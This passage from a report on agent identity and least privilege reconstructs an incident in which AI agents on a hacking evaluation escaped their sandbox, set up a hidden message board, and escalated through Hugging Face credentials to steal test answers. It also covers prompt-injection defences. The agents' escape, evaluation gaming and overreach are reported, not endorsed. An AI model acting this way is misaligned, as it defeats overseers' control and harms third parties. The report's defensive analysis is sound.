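None of these methods checks whether a request is sensible. A malicious ticket changes only the text the assistant's model reads, so attestation gives the same result before and after the model reads it, and any holder-bound token still comes from its rightful holder.

Workload identity could have changed more at PocketOS than in the Supabase demonstration. At PocketOS, the agent used a token it found in a file, and a program that obtained its credential when it ran would not have needed to leave one there. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent used the connection the developer had given it. Replacing that connection's credential every five minutes would have made no difference, because the agent needed only a few seconds and would have had a valid credential throughout.

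### What should an agent's identity identify?

The program's name is usually enough for a scheduled job, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its model and on the text it has read. The shop could record any of the following:

| Candidate | Example | What an investigator could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | support-assistant | Which software made the call | It is the same for every ticket |
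| Model version | The exact model in use | Whether an update changed the behaviour | The shop can't inspect a model that another company runs |
| Session | One customer's conversation | Which text the model had read | It creates a very large number of short-lived identities |
| Task | A refund for one order | What the call was for | Someone must define the task before the agent starts |

Kasselman and colleagues favour giving the program an identifier that stays the same throughout its life. They treat the task, which they call the agent's "mission", as a matter for authorisation. Somebody has to translate it from ordinary language into a list of permissions before the agent requests access, and the draft doesn't specify how. For a single operation, they recommend a transaction token, which records details such as the amount of a payment. If the shop's refund system received a token for £20,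 an intruder could not reuse it to refund £200.

In Salowey and colleagues' architecture, an identifier may represent a logical workload, a service or a single running copy, and the receiving system has to interpret it as the issuer intended. For example, if the shop blocks an identifier to stop one faulty copy of the assistant, but the identifier covers every copy, it will shut down customer support.

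Carleton, who works for Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is concerned that the people who create agents usually can't issue credentials for the services those agents use. Companies therefore give all their agents one shared credential, and nobody can tell from a service's records which agent did what. Carleton proposes a separate identifier for each agent that a customer creates on a hosting platform. A company might have one agent for each chat channel or code repository, and each agent might last for months. The identifier is a meaningless string that never changes and is never reused for another agent. Separate fields hold the agent's name, groups, roles and current channel.

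Agents that start other agents raise the same problem. At the IETF's meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that act with the credentials of the agent that started them, so the receiving service attributes every request to the parent. Rampalli wants a record of each step in the chain. Another participant asked how the agents could share a credential that required proof of possession. That depends on where the key is, since sub-agents in the same process as their parent can all use its key.

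The Confidential Computing Consortium's *TWI Reference Architecture* (2025) defines a workload more strictly, as only the software and configuration that remote attestation can check. The consortium promotes hardware that protects programs while they run. Under its definition, the shop could include the assistant's code and standing instructions in the workload. It could not include a customer's ticket, or a model on another company's servers unless that company supplied attestation for the model.

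Others doubt that an agent is simply a workload. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, by Ni and Liu of Huawei (2026), proposes independent identities for agents within the WIMSE framework. At the July meeting, one participant opposed adopting the draft by Kasselman and colleagues because it "conflates" definitions. Another, Pam D., asked whether an agent with only a client ID and a secret counts as a workload. Several others supported the draft, including its co-author Nick Steele of OpenAI.

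In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) objects that a service account doesn't record who is responsible for an agent, what it may do, how independently it may act or what evidence it must leave. Bradshaw's invented example is a purchasing agent that reuses an existing account with broad permissions and changes suppliers' bank details. But Bradshaw writes that an identity's label matters less than the controls attached to it. Kasselman and colleagues could accept most of those controls as policy, so the two positions are closer than Bradshaw's title suggests.

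The strongest argument for keeping a program's identifier the same across model updates and conversations is that administrators would otherwise have to rewrite permissions constantly or write rules so broad that the identifier no longer mattered. The model version is still worth recording in a separate field, because OpenAI's tests found large differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in how often they overstepped. A session number in the log would let the shop find the ticket that preceded a bad email. Both fields help an investigator only if the model can't control the program that writes them, since an agent that can edit its own log can change which session it appears to belong to.

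## How did one compromised worker lead to control of whole clusters at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a test of hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They got in through a dataset worker, a program that processes the files users upload. After that, they rarely needed another software flaw because they used credentials and permissions that Hugging Face had already issued. Most of these gave them access to others with more authority.

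The main sources are Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline, and a report that OpenAI published a month later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, so the two are not fully independent. Hugging Face also made corrections after publication. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions changes to the stated length of the campaign and the description of the datasets.

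### The dataset worker

The agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset. OpenAI reported that the agents used exposed tokens like these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to widen their access. On 11 July, a malicious dataset caused a worker to return its environment, the values a program receives when it starts. These included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Later that day, a different flaw let the agents run their own commands on a worker.

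The worker also had a token for its service account and access to an internal database. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents read from this database but never wrote to it.

A program that opens strangers' files needs little more than the file and somewhere to save the result. Hugging Face could have opened the files in a sandbox with no credentials and had a separate program save the results. The agents could still have used the same flaws to run code there, but they would have had no service identity to use.

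### The machine's own role

Each worker ran on a virtual machine that had its own role in the cluster. The agents obtained this role's credentials from the instance metadata service, and the control plane then accepted their requests as coming from the machine.

A Kubernetes machine requests tokens for the programs it runs, so the agents could now request them too. trackr.live distinguishes this from theft because the agents didn't have to copy an existing token.

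The worker had no evident need for the machine's credentials. After the incident, according to noze, Hugging Face blocked every pod in the cluster from reaching the metadata service.

### The storage driver's account

One of the accounts the agents requested tokens for belonged to a storage driver, software that connects disks to pods. The tokens lasted 24 hours. The driver's role also allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster.

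The agents used that permission to create a privileged pod, which has direct access to the machine it runs on, and took full control of that machine. They then spread to eleven machines using software that restarted itself. According to trackr.live, deleting the pods alone would not have removed the software.

Hugging Face could have stopped this step by removing the driver's permission to create pods across the cluster. It could also have used admission control, a check Kubernetes makes before accepting a new pod, to refuse privileged pods that mount the machine's disk. This rule would have needed a short list of exceptions, because some system software needs such pods.

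A shorter token lifetime would have helped less, because the agents could have requested a new token whenever one expired.

### The secret with 136 keys

Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets. The agents used their new access to read several, including a production secret that contained 136 keys. Kubernetes grants access to a secret as a whole, so a service that needed one of the keys could also read the other 135.

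Two of the keys were especially useful to the agents. One was for the company's virtual private network (VPN), which connects its machines privately over the internet. It carried a tag meant for automated build jobs, and noze reports that the agents used it to reach 181 devices. The other was the credential for an internal connector.

Encryption didn't prevent any of this. Amazon's Kubernetes service encrypts stored secrets by default, but trackr.live explains that the control plane decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it. Encryption protects against someone who steals the disk, which the agents didn't need to do.

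A separate secret for each service would have allowed narrower access. An account with permission to read every secret could still have collected all 136 keys, but an account that needed only one would have exposed only that one. Hugging Face could also have restricted the VPN key to the machines that run build jobs.

### The connector shared across clusters

The connector was part of a tool for managing access to Hugging Face's clusters. According to noze, a provisioning error had put the connector's account in system:masters, a built-in Kubernetes group whose members can do anything in a cluster. The account's credential worked in more than one cluster. trackr.live cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second.

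With a separate credential for each cluster, a stolen credential would have worked on only one cluster, but it would still have carried excessive rights there. Members of the system:masters group bypass the cluster's ordinary permission rules, so an administrator can't restrict such an account by editing those rules. The administrator has to remove the account from the group and give it a role that covers only the connector's work.

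OpenAI's description of this step is more limited. It says the agents used the connector's credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and obtained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster. OpenAI dates this to around midnight, while noze, following Hugging Face's timeline, gives 22:43 UTC. OpenAI also reported that the agents had read the connector's secret with the worker's service-account token, a shorter route than the one through the storage driver.

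OpenAI and Hugging Face agree that the agents gained control in more than one cluster. OpenAI reported that the agents created a privileged pod in a second cluster, and it summarised the result as administrative and machine-level access across multiple clusters. The companies disagree about what the connector contributed. OpenAI may have been describing what the agents did with the credential, and Hugging Face what the credential allowed. What the credential allowed matters more for the repair, because Hugging Face had to treat both clusters as compromised even if the agents had only listed the contents of one.

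### The signing key

Hugging Face kept the signing key for some of its identity tokens in a Kubernetes secret. The agents read the key and began making their own tokens.

This step brought them close to their goal. On 12 July, an agent used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a collection of hacking exercises related to the test. OpenAI also reported that a forged token worked on Hugging Face's internal storage service.

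It is less clear how much else the key could give access to. As trackr.live points out, the forged tokens worked on the services the agents tried, but that doesn't show that every service trusting the key would have accepted them.

The signing program discussed earlier, which checks each token before signing it, would have kept the key out of the agents' reach. Hugging Face could also have used a different key for each service. A stolen key for the storage service would then not have worked anywhere else, though it would still have let the agents download the CyberGym file if that service accepted it.

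### The code-repository app

The last identity in the chain was a GitHub App, an account that lets software work with code on GitHub. It could change files and open pull requests (proposed code changes) in a few of Hugging Face's internal repositories.

The agents downloaded four private repositories. On 13 July, they changed files in a private repository and opened a draft pull request. The draft started an automated build, which they used to send a signal to an outside address. According to OpenAI, nobody merged, released or deployed the change.

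If the app only needed to read code, read-only access would have prevented the proposal. If it needed to propose changes, Hugging Face could have required a person to approve each one before any automated build ran. Requiring approval only before merging would have been too late to stop the signal.

### How far and how fast the access spread

A review of the worker's permissions would not have revealed that it could lead to control of a cluster. The earlier formula for PocketOS's agent combined the permissions an agent was given with those it could find. At Hugging Face, each credential the agents found led to more, so the calculation has to be repeated:

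Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ R(Cₙ)

C₀ is the set of credentials within the worker's reach, and R(Cₙ) is the set of further credentials that someone with Cₙ can read, request or make. Each round adds R(Cₙ) to the set. Once a round adds nothing new, the combined permissions of all the credentials in the set show what someone who controls the worker could do. An administrator who reviewed each account separately might have found the storage driver's role slightly too broad and the worker's role harmless, and missed the route between them.

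OpenAI and noze give times for several of the steps:

| Time (UTC) | What the agents gained |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | The credentials in a worker's environment |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The ability to run commands on a worker |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Control of a machine, through a privileged pod |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Administrator rights, through the connector |
| 12 July, 09:50 | Access to internal storage, with a forged token |
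| 13 July, 00:50 | Copies of private source code |

Based on these times, the agents gained administrator rights 6 hours and 36 minutes after their first command on a worker. OpenAI reports that they went from the first worker to administrative and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. In total, the agents ran code on 41 workers.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July. According to noze's daily breakdown, 7,677 of them (44%) happened on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds.

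Many agents contributed to the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 that used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* puts the number involved in the attack at 700. The second figure may be lower because an agent could use the board without attacking Hugging Face.

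### What the agents could not do

Some of Hugging Face's limits worked. One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, took over a different worker and obtained its machine's temporary credentials. It could read information about that machine and its pod. When it tried to list more of the cluster or read Kubernetes secrets, the control plane denied the requests, according to OpenAI.

Other agents with the same kind of credential got much further because they used it to request a token for the storage driver. The machine's role restricted what it could read directly far more than which identities it could obtain. An administrator who tested only whether the machine could read secrets directly would have found that it couldn't, and would have missed this route.

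Hugging Face's source code protections also held in the most important respect. trackr.live reports that a policy on what the build system may run stopped malicious changes to the build scripts. The policy applied when the build system was about to act, whether or not the proposed change came from a trusted app. Hugging Face also found that its published software matched the expected hashes.

noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, but OpenAI described a change to a private repository and a branch that was later deleted. The review may have covered only commits and branches that still existed. Either way, the agents used the app's write access, so the absence of a shipped change doesn't mean the app's permissions were safe.

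The loss of customer data was small. The agents accessed five datasets, all apparently related to the test they were taking, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The damage was probably limited more by the agents' goal of finding answers to the test than by Hugging Face's controls. An attacker with the same administrator rights who wanted customer records could have done much more damage.

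### One credential for many workloads at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar weakness. Its test environments downloaded software from an internal package service, and many workloads shared a credential that let agents write to the service as well as read from it. In May, agents began leaving notes there for one another, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI reported that this early board did not require the agents to exploit any flaw.

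A read-only credential would have prevented those notes. A separate credential for each workload would have made it easier to identify who wrote them.

In late June, agents used the shared credential and a flaw in the service to become its administrators. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the intrusion at Hugging Face. This corrected a real mistake, but the agents found other ways to use the service within days. OpenAI later removed the service from that environment.

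On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package service used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a leftover copy of the key and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. They then obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 secrets from its secrets manager. OpenAI reported that this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

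### Why the alerts did not bring a timely response

Hugging Face's security tools detected the intrusion while it was happening. They connected the related signals but did not raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team, according to trackr.live and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. noze blames the delay on a failure to connect the signals. That is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, which says that connecting the signals revealed the compromise.

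The timing probably made things worse, because 11 July was a Saturday and the agents spread through the clusters over the weekend. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off their network access. By then, almost 40 hours had passed since the connector gave them administrator rights.

The individual signals were also weak. SANS, a security training organisation, describes them as low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. The agents sent their commands through ordinary public websites, which a system that checks sites' reputations would not flag, and encrypted much of the traffic. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the agents' encryption.

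During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Because it could run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, it also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

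Staff at OpenAI received alerts but decided the tests could continue. An alert on 27 June led responders to the evaluation and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the package service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again just after midnight.

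OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signs. It stopped the evaluation after another alert on 19 July, six days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face. The next day, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

### The repairs

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It introduced stricter admission controls, which address the step where the agents created a privileged pod. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

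In September, Swarm traces found that links containing Hugging Face keys had been publicly readable for more than two months. Hugging Face confirmed that it had revoked the keys in July, so anyone who found them could not use them.

Besides a replacement credential, the connector needs a separate credential for each cluster and an account outside the administrators' group.

OpenAI now requires risky test code to run inside virtual machines, with separate network controls at two layers. It is also expanding a system in which one AI model monitors another's written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

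A response within an hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took more than six hours to get from a worker to the connector. OpenAI believes, with hindsight, that its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But as the alert of 27 June showed, a page helps only if the person who receives it stops the test. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

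### Ordinary mistakes or a new kind of attacker?

Hugging Face described the individual weaknesses as familiar and said a capable person could have found and exploited them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* therefore recommends familiar remedies, including least privilege and short-lived credentials. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* divides the escalation into twelve steps. In ten, the agents read something, and in the other two they made a token from something they had already read. Delinea sells software for controlling access to credentials, so this interpretation suits its business, but it fits the chain Hugging Face documented.

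*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) applies the same argument to OpenAI, whose supposedly isolated agents could all reach one shared service with network access. Horatau considers this a classic design error.

Others think an autonomous attacker changed the problem. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Most of the 17,600 actions led nowhere, but the agents could keep trying after thousands of failures, while the defenders had to find the few successful steps among them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) argues that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a similar view among researchers about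 containing agents at AI companies.

The evidence for persistence is stronger than the evidence for speed. A small team with good scripts could probably match one action every 11 seconds for a while. People would find it much harder to keep going for days, rebuild their tools each time a temporary sandbox ended, and return to leads that had already failed. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and the test gave it a reason to persist, because 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

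Excessive permissions explain most of what happened after the agents got into Hugging Face. Without the connector, the agents would still have had eleven machines, a VPN key and a set of cloud credentials, and they would probably have kept trying, so Hugging Face needed several independent limits. It also had less time to find its mistakes than it might have expected. According to noze, the connector's error was years old, but the agents found it within a day of entering the first worker.

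Permissions explain less of what happened at OpenAI, where the agents also relied on previously unknown flaws.

Persistence can also expose an attacker. SANS recommends planting fake credentials because agents can't easily tell them from real ones, and OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind. If one of the 136 keys had been a decoy, no legitimate program would have had a reason to use it, so an agent that tried every key would have set off a much clearer alarm than the weak signals Hugging Face had to interpret that weekend.

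## How narrow can a service's permissions be made?

Several of the programs in the Hugging Face intrusion, such as the storage driver, could do far more than their jobs required. The usual remedy is least privilege, one of eight principles for designing secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko was still using the original page to teach a university security course in 2017 (*Principles*).

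Saltzer and Schroeder gave two main reasons for the principle of least privilege. A program with few privileges does less damage when something goes wrong, and an investigator has fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

### Excess privilege

Let G be the set of privileges that a program has and N the set that its job needs. The excess privilege is

E = G \ N

which means everything in G that is not in N. If N contains something that G lacks, the program can't finish the job. Under perfect least privilege, G = N.

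Several policies may together determine G. In Amazon's cloud, an administrator writes a policy for an identity and can add a permissions boundary, which caps what such a policy can grant. A program that requests a temporary credential can also attach a session policy, which narrows that one credential. With some exceptions, mainly for policies attached to the data itself, the program gets only what all three allow:

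G = I ∩ B ∩ S

Here I is the identity's policy, B the boundary and S the session policy. Suppose the online shop's support assistant uses a cloud database with three tables, and the shop applies the limits one after another:

| Limit | What it allows | Permissions left |
|---|---|---|
| Identity's policy | Reading, changing and deleting in the orders, customers and payments tables | 9 |
| Boundary | Reading any table | 3 |
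| Session policy | Any action on the orders and customers tables | 2 |

The assistant needs to read both of the remaining tables, so it has no excess privilege if we count by table. But a ticket about a late parcel concerns one order, and if the orders table has 200,000 rows, the assistant can also read 199,999 unrelated orders. The size of E depends on how finely we describe the privileges, and a list of tables doesn't show any excess within each table.

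### What can a permission limit?

A permission can be narrow in at least seven ways:

| Dimension | A limit for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Action | Read orders, but never change them |
| Resource | The orders table, but not the payments table |
| Row or field | This customer's order, without the payment details |
| Time | Only while the ticket is open |
| Rate | 20 refunds an hour |
| Amount | £50 per refund |
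| Destination | Only the email address on the order |

Limits on rate and amount work best together. With both limits in the table, a thief who has the assistant's refund credential for an hour can take at most £1,000. If only the amount were limited, the thief could issue thousands of small refunds, and if only the rate were limited, a single refund could be very large.

Permissions can also be limited by time, which is easy to overlook. If the assistant spends ten minutes a day issuing refunds but has permission to issue them all day, it doesn't need that permission for the other 23 hours and 50 minutes. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes this problem from the authorisation of individual calls. An agent may have had permission for every call it made and still keep that permission long after its last use.

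A limit on destinations can block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a test of a strict list of permitted payees on simulated banking tasks. The list stopped the payments that attackers had requested, but it also stopped a customer's first payment to a new payee. When there was no attack, two current models completed 100% of their tasks without the list and 80% with it. No attack had succeeded against either model without the list, so in this small test it reduced the number of tasks they completed and had no measurable benefit. The shop would have a similar problem if its assistant could write only to the address on the order, because some customers write from a new one.

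### Coarse scopes in real products

A developer can use these limits only if the other service supports them. Most OAuth scopes cover a type of action on a broad class of data. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope describes an operator, such as starting a transfer, whereas a user's task calls for a specific operation, with a particular amount and recipient. A bank's server can't distinguish the transfer the user wanted from any other transfer within the scope.

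Many widely used services limit how narrowly permissions can be set. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues point out in *MiniScope* (2025) that Slack's standard permission to send messages typically covers every user in a workspace. Mellafe Zuvic found that Stripe's restricted keys limit the type of action but not the amount or the recipient. According to Podala Narasimha, a Kubernetes role can't allow an agent to change how many copies of a program are running while forbidding it to reduce the number to zero. An administrator has to add that rule through admission control, a check that Hugging Face could have used to refuse privileged pods.

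Scope names can also be misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that Google Calendar's scope for reading events authorises fewer methods (operations a program can call) than its scope for reading public events, even though the first sounds broader. In Microsoft's Outlook, Mail.ReadWrite doesn't cover everything that Mail.Read does. A developer who chooses scopes by name may therefore grant too much or too little.

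*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) uses Google's and Microsoft's tables of the methods that each scope authorises. Listing a user's Google Analytics accounts takes one method, but the narrowest scopes that allow it authorise 73 and 148 methods. A program given either scope therefore gets at least 72 methods it doesn't need.

### When there is no single smallest grant

The Google Analytics example also shows that "least" can be ambiguous. Xu calls a grant sufficient if it authorises every operation in the task, and considers it smaller than another grant only if the operations it authorises are a proper subset of those the other authorises. If each grant authorises something the other doesn't, neither is smaller.

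Reading a project's description in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, requires one of two such grants. The first authorises 286 methods across 10 services and includes permission to change BigQuery data. The second authorises 565 methods across 27 services but is read-only. A company worried about tampering would probably choose the second, and one worried about disclosure might choose the first.

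Xu found no single smallest grant of permissions for 30% to 33% of the tasks in Microsoft Graph, the main interface to Microsoft 365, and for about 3% of the Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' own tables, so these rates describe the permission systems, not the tasks that agents usually perform.

Microsoft assigns almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the levels often aren't enough to choose between permissions. For one task, the two smallest grants are both level 4, but one gives access to 355 of Microsoft Graph's endpoints (the addresses that programs call) and the other to 11.

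Xu also asked six leading models to choose among grants that were all sufficient for the task. They avoided plainly excessive grants in 99% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22% they passed over an option that was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which counted operations, writes, services and administrative powers. The models were much better at rejecting excessive grants than at weighing two reasonable ones. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

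### How much excess do services have in practice?

The most useful evidence compares the permissions a program requests with those it uses. *OAuthHub* (2026) makes this comparison for 11 randomly selected apps from Google's marketplace. The researchers installed the apps, tried their main features and recorded which data the apps requested. Canvas, which schools use for assignments, asked for full access to a user's Google Drive but used it only to read files so that students could select one to submit. Slack's Drive add-on could see, edit, create and delete every file, although it needed only to create files and change who could see them. Testing only the main features may miss a rare but legitimate use, so this kind of comparison can overstate how much unneeded access an app requests.

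Zhu and colleagues studied connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to a user's accounts elsewhere. They compared the permissions each connector requested with the narrowest ones that would support its tools. Six connectors had excess permissions in late 2025:

| Connector | Methods allowed | Methods under the narrowest sufficient permissions | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 36% |
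| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 58% |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 59% |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 43% |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 | 40% |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 9% |

ChatGPT's interface listed read-only tools for Gmail and Google Calendar, but the connectors' permissions also allowed changes and deletions. Claude's connectors for the same two services had no excess permissions. The last column may understate the problem, because even the narrowest scopes can include methods that a connector's tools never call.

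In the largest of these studies, *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) found more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 apps but could get both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They grouped these by purpose and looked for apps whose permissions differed sharply from those of similar apps. Three detection methods all flagged the same 139 apps (13%). Almost 40% of AI translation apps requested a single permission, while others with similar functions requested 10 to 20.

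Some of the 139 unusual apps had fewer permissions than their peers, so an unusual app isn't necessarily over-privileged. But Longo and colleagues did find apps that could read and change an entire organisation's directory, calendars, chats or files for no clear reason. One word in a permission's name can greatly widen an app's access. User.Read lets an app read the signed-in user's profile, while User.Read.All lets it read everyone's.

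This evidence comes from apps that connect to office software, and it doesn't show how much of its access a cloud service account uses. An organisation can find out for its own accounts by comparing each one's permissions with several months of its logs. Removing permissions that seem unused requires care, since a job that runs once a year may not appear in those logs.

### What official guidance asks for

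Official guidance supports least privilege for agents but doesn't settle how to work out which permissions an agent needs. Booth and colleagues put that question to industry on behalf of NIST. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges in its top ten for agentic applications. Narrow, separate accounts also reduce the accountability gaps that CISA and its partners warned about in May 2026, because when an account has only one job, someone reading its logs can tell what a request was probably for.

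Podala Narasimha, whose list of threats partly follows OWASP's, gives more concrete advice for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. An administrator should set permissions for each class of task, not once for a whole product. The agent should have read-only access by default, within one named part of the cluster. It should never have a role that allows changes across the whole cluster.

### Counting disclosure paths

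Reviewers who consider each permission separately can approve both access to data and a way to send it out, and miss that the two together would let a service leak the data. Surapani and colleagues consider the lack of limits on combined access one of the main gaps in current systems for controlling agents.

A simple count gives a rough idea of the exposure. If an identity can read from a set of sources S and write to a set of outside destinations D, the number of possible disclosure paths is

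|S| × |D|

Suppose the shop's assistant now reads six sources: tickets, orders, customer profiles, returns, staff notes and product manuals. It can write to four outside destinations: email, text messages, a public help forum and the courier's enquiry form. Data from any source can end up at any destination, so there are 24 paths. (The company that hosts the language model also receives what the assistant reads. The count leaves it out because the shop has already chosen to share that data with it.)

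The shop then replaces the assistant with two programs that have separate service accounts. One program, the reader, can access all six sources but no outside destination. The other, the sender, can read only orders and write only to email. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "confinement" for situations like the reader's, in which a program can access data but can't release it.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Disclosure paths |
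|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 6 × 4 | 24 |
| Reader and sender with no connection | (6 × 0) + (1 × 1) | 1 |
| Reader passes text to the sender | 6 × 1 | 6 |
| Reader passes text to a sender with all four destinations | 6 × 4 | 24 |

The second arrangement is safe but not very useful. The sender can tell customers where their parcels are, but it has no information about returns, and the reader can't reply to anyone. The shop will soon want the reader to draft replies for the sender to email. Once the reader does this, information from all six sources can reach outsiders again, even though the reader still has no permission to send email.

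Shared storage or a shared credential can create the same kind of connection without anyone planning it, as Cline's cache and Hugging Face's connector did.

The shop can keep the connection and restrict what passes through it. Suppose the reader may send only an order number and a choice from 16 standard replies. Each choice carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. An 11-digit phone number contains about 37 bits, so a hijacked reader would need ten emails to leak one number through its choice of replies. With a limit of three emails per ticket, the attacker would need four tickets.

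But standard replies can't explain how to descale a coffee machine, so the shop could use a third program for product questions. This program would write freely but read only the current ticket and the manuals. That would add two paths, both fairly harmless. The count gives every path equal weight, so the shop still has to decide which ones matter. It also needs a separate review for unauthorised writing.

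Paths are harder to count when a company has many agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for dangerous combinations across departments at the design stage. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan suggests a maximum set of permissions for each role, along with policies that prohibit particular combinations of tools.

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, applied this kind of analysis. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's resources, and mathematical proofs show that it enforces its rules in certain configurations. An agent on seL4 can use a tool or pass work to another agent only if it holds a capability, in Hardy's sense, for doing so. In one example, a team of agents pays suppliers. One agent can approve a payment and another can make it, so neither can pay anyone alone.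 Because all the capabilities are fixed before the system starts, Alhindi could trace how information might flow through the whole team and find risks that checking each agent separately would miss.

Alhindi tested the limits on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material. Successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%, with no significant drop in completed tasks. The kernel blocked 73% of attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's code. But it doesn't inspect the messages that agents send one another, so an instruction hidden in a supplier's email can still pass between them through permitted channels. The approach also requires a team whose members and tools are known in advance, which makes it better suited to a support desk than to a general assistant.

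### Deriving permissions automatically

A person can work out the permissions for a few fixed programs, but an agent may need a different set for every request. Zhu and colleagues designed MiniScope to calculate the set each time:

1. MiniScope uses each service's public documentation to list the methods that every scope authorises.
2. The agent submits a plan of the methods it intends to call.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
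4. The user approves any scopes that the agent doesn't already have.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes. If the call passes, it adds the real credential, which the agent never receives.

In the third step, the solver chooses a value of 0 or 1 for each scope s, where xₛ = 1 means that the agent gets the scope. It minimises

Σ cost(s) · xₛ

on the condition that at least one chosen scope authorises each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorises. Xu's BigQuery example shows the effect of that choice. A solver that counts methods would prefer the scope with 286 methods to the one with 565, and so would give the agent permission to change data when it only needed to read.

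Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. For comparison, they asked language models to choose the scopes. Leading commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and open-weight models did so 20% to 34% of the time. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time a request took, while using a model to choose scopes cost about $0.063 extra for each complex request. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope interrupted the user on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. The evaluation did not count failed tasks.

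MiniScope calculates the permissions that a plan needs, which may differ from those the task needs. If an email contains a hidden instruction to delete messages, the agent may add the deletion to its plan, and the solver will find a scope for it. The safeguard is the user's approval, because a request for permission to delete looks odd when the task was only to reply. But the user gets no such request if the hidden instruction needs no new scope.

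*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) derives narrower permissions, which also restrict the values passed in each call. A language model writes rules from the user's task and revises them as the agent gathers information. For example, once the agent has looked up a colleague's username, a new rule may let it send messages only to that person. A solver compares each revision with the previous rules, and Progent applies the revision automatically if it only removes permissions. Any other revision requires approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of revisions needed approval, and the rate of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

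A low attack rate can hide a lot of excess privilege, since an attack also fails if the agent ignores the planted instruction. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, therefore measured the excess directly. For each of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, they generated calls that the task didn't need and checked whether each system would allow them. Their measure is

leakage = (total weight of the unneeded calls allowed) ÷ (total weight of all unneeded calls tested)

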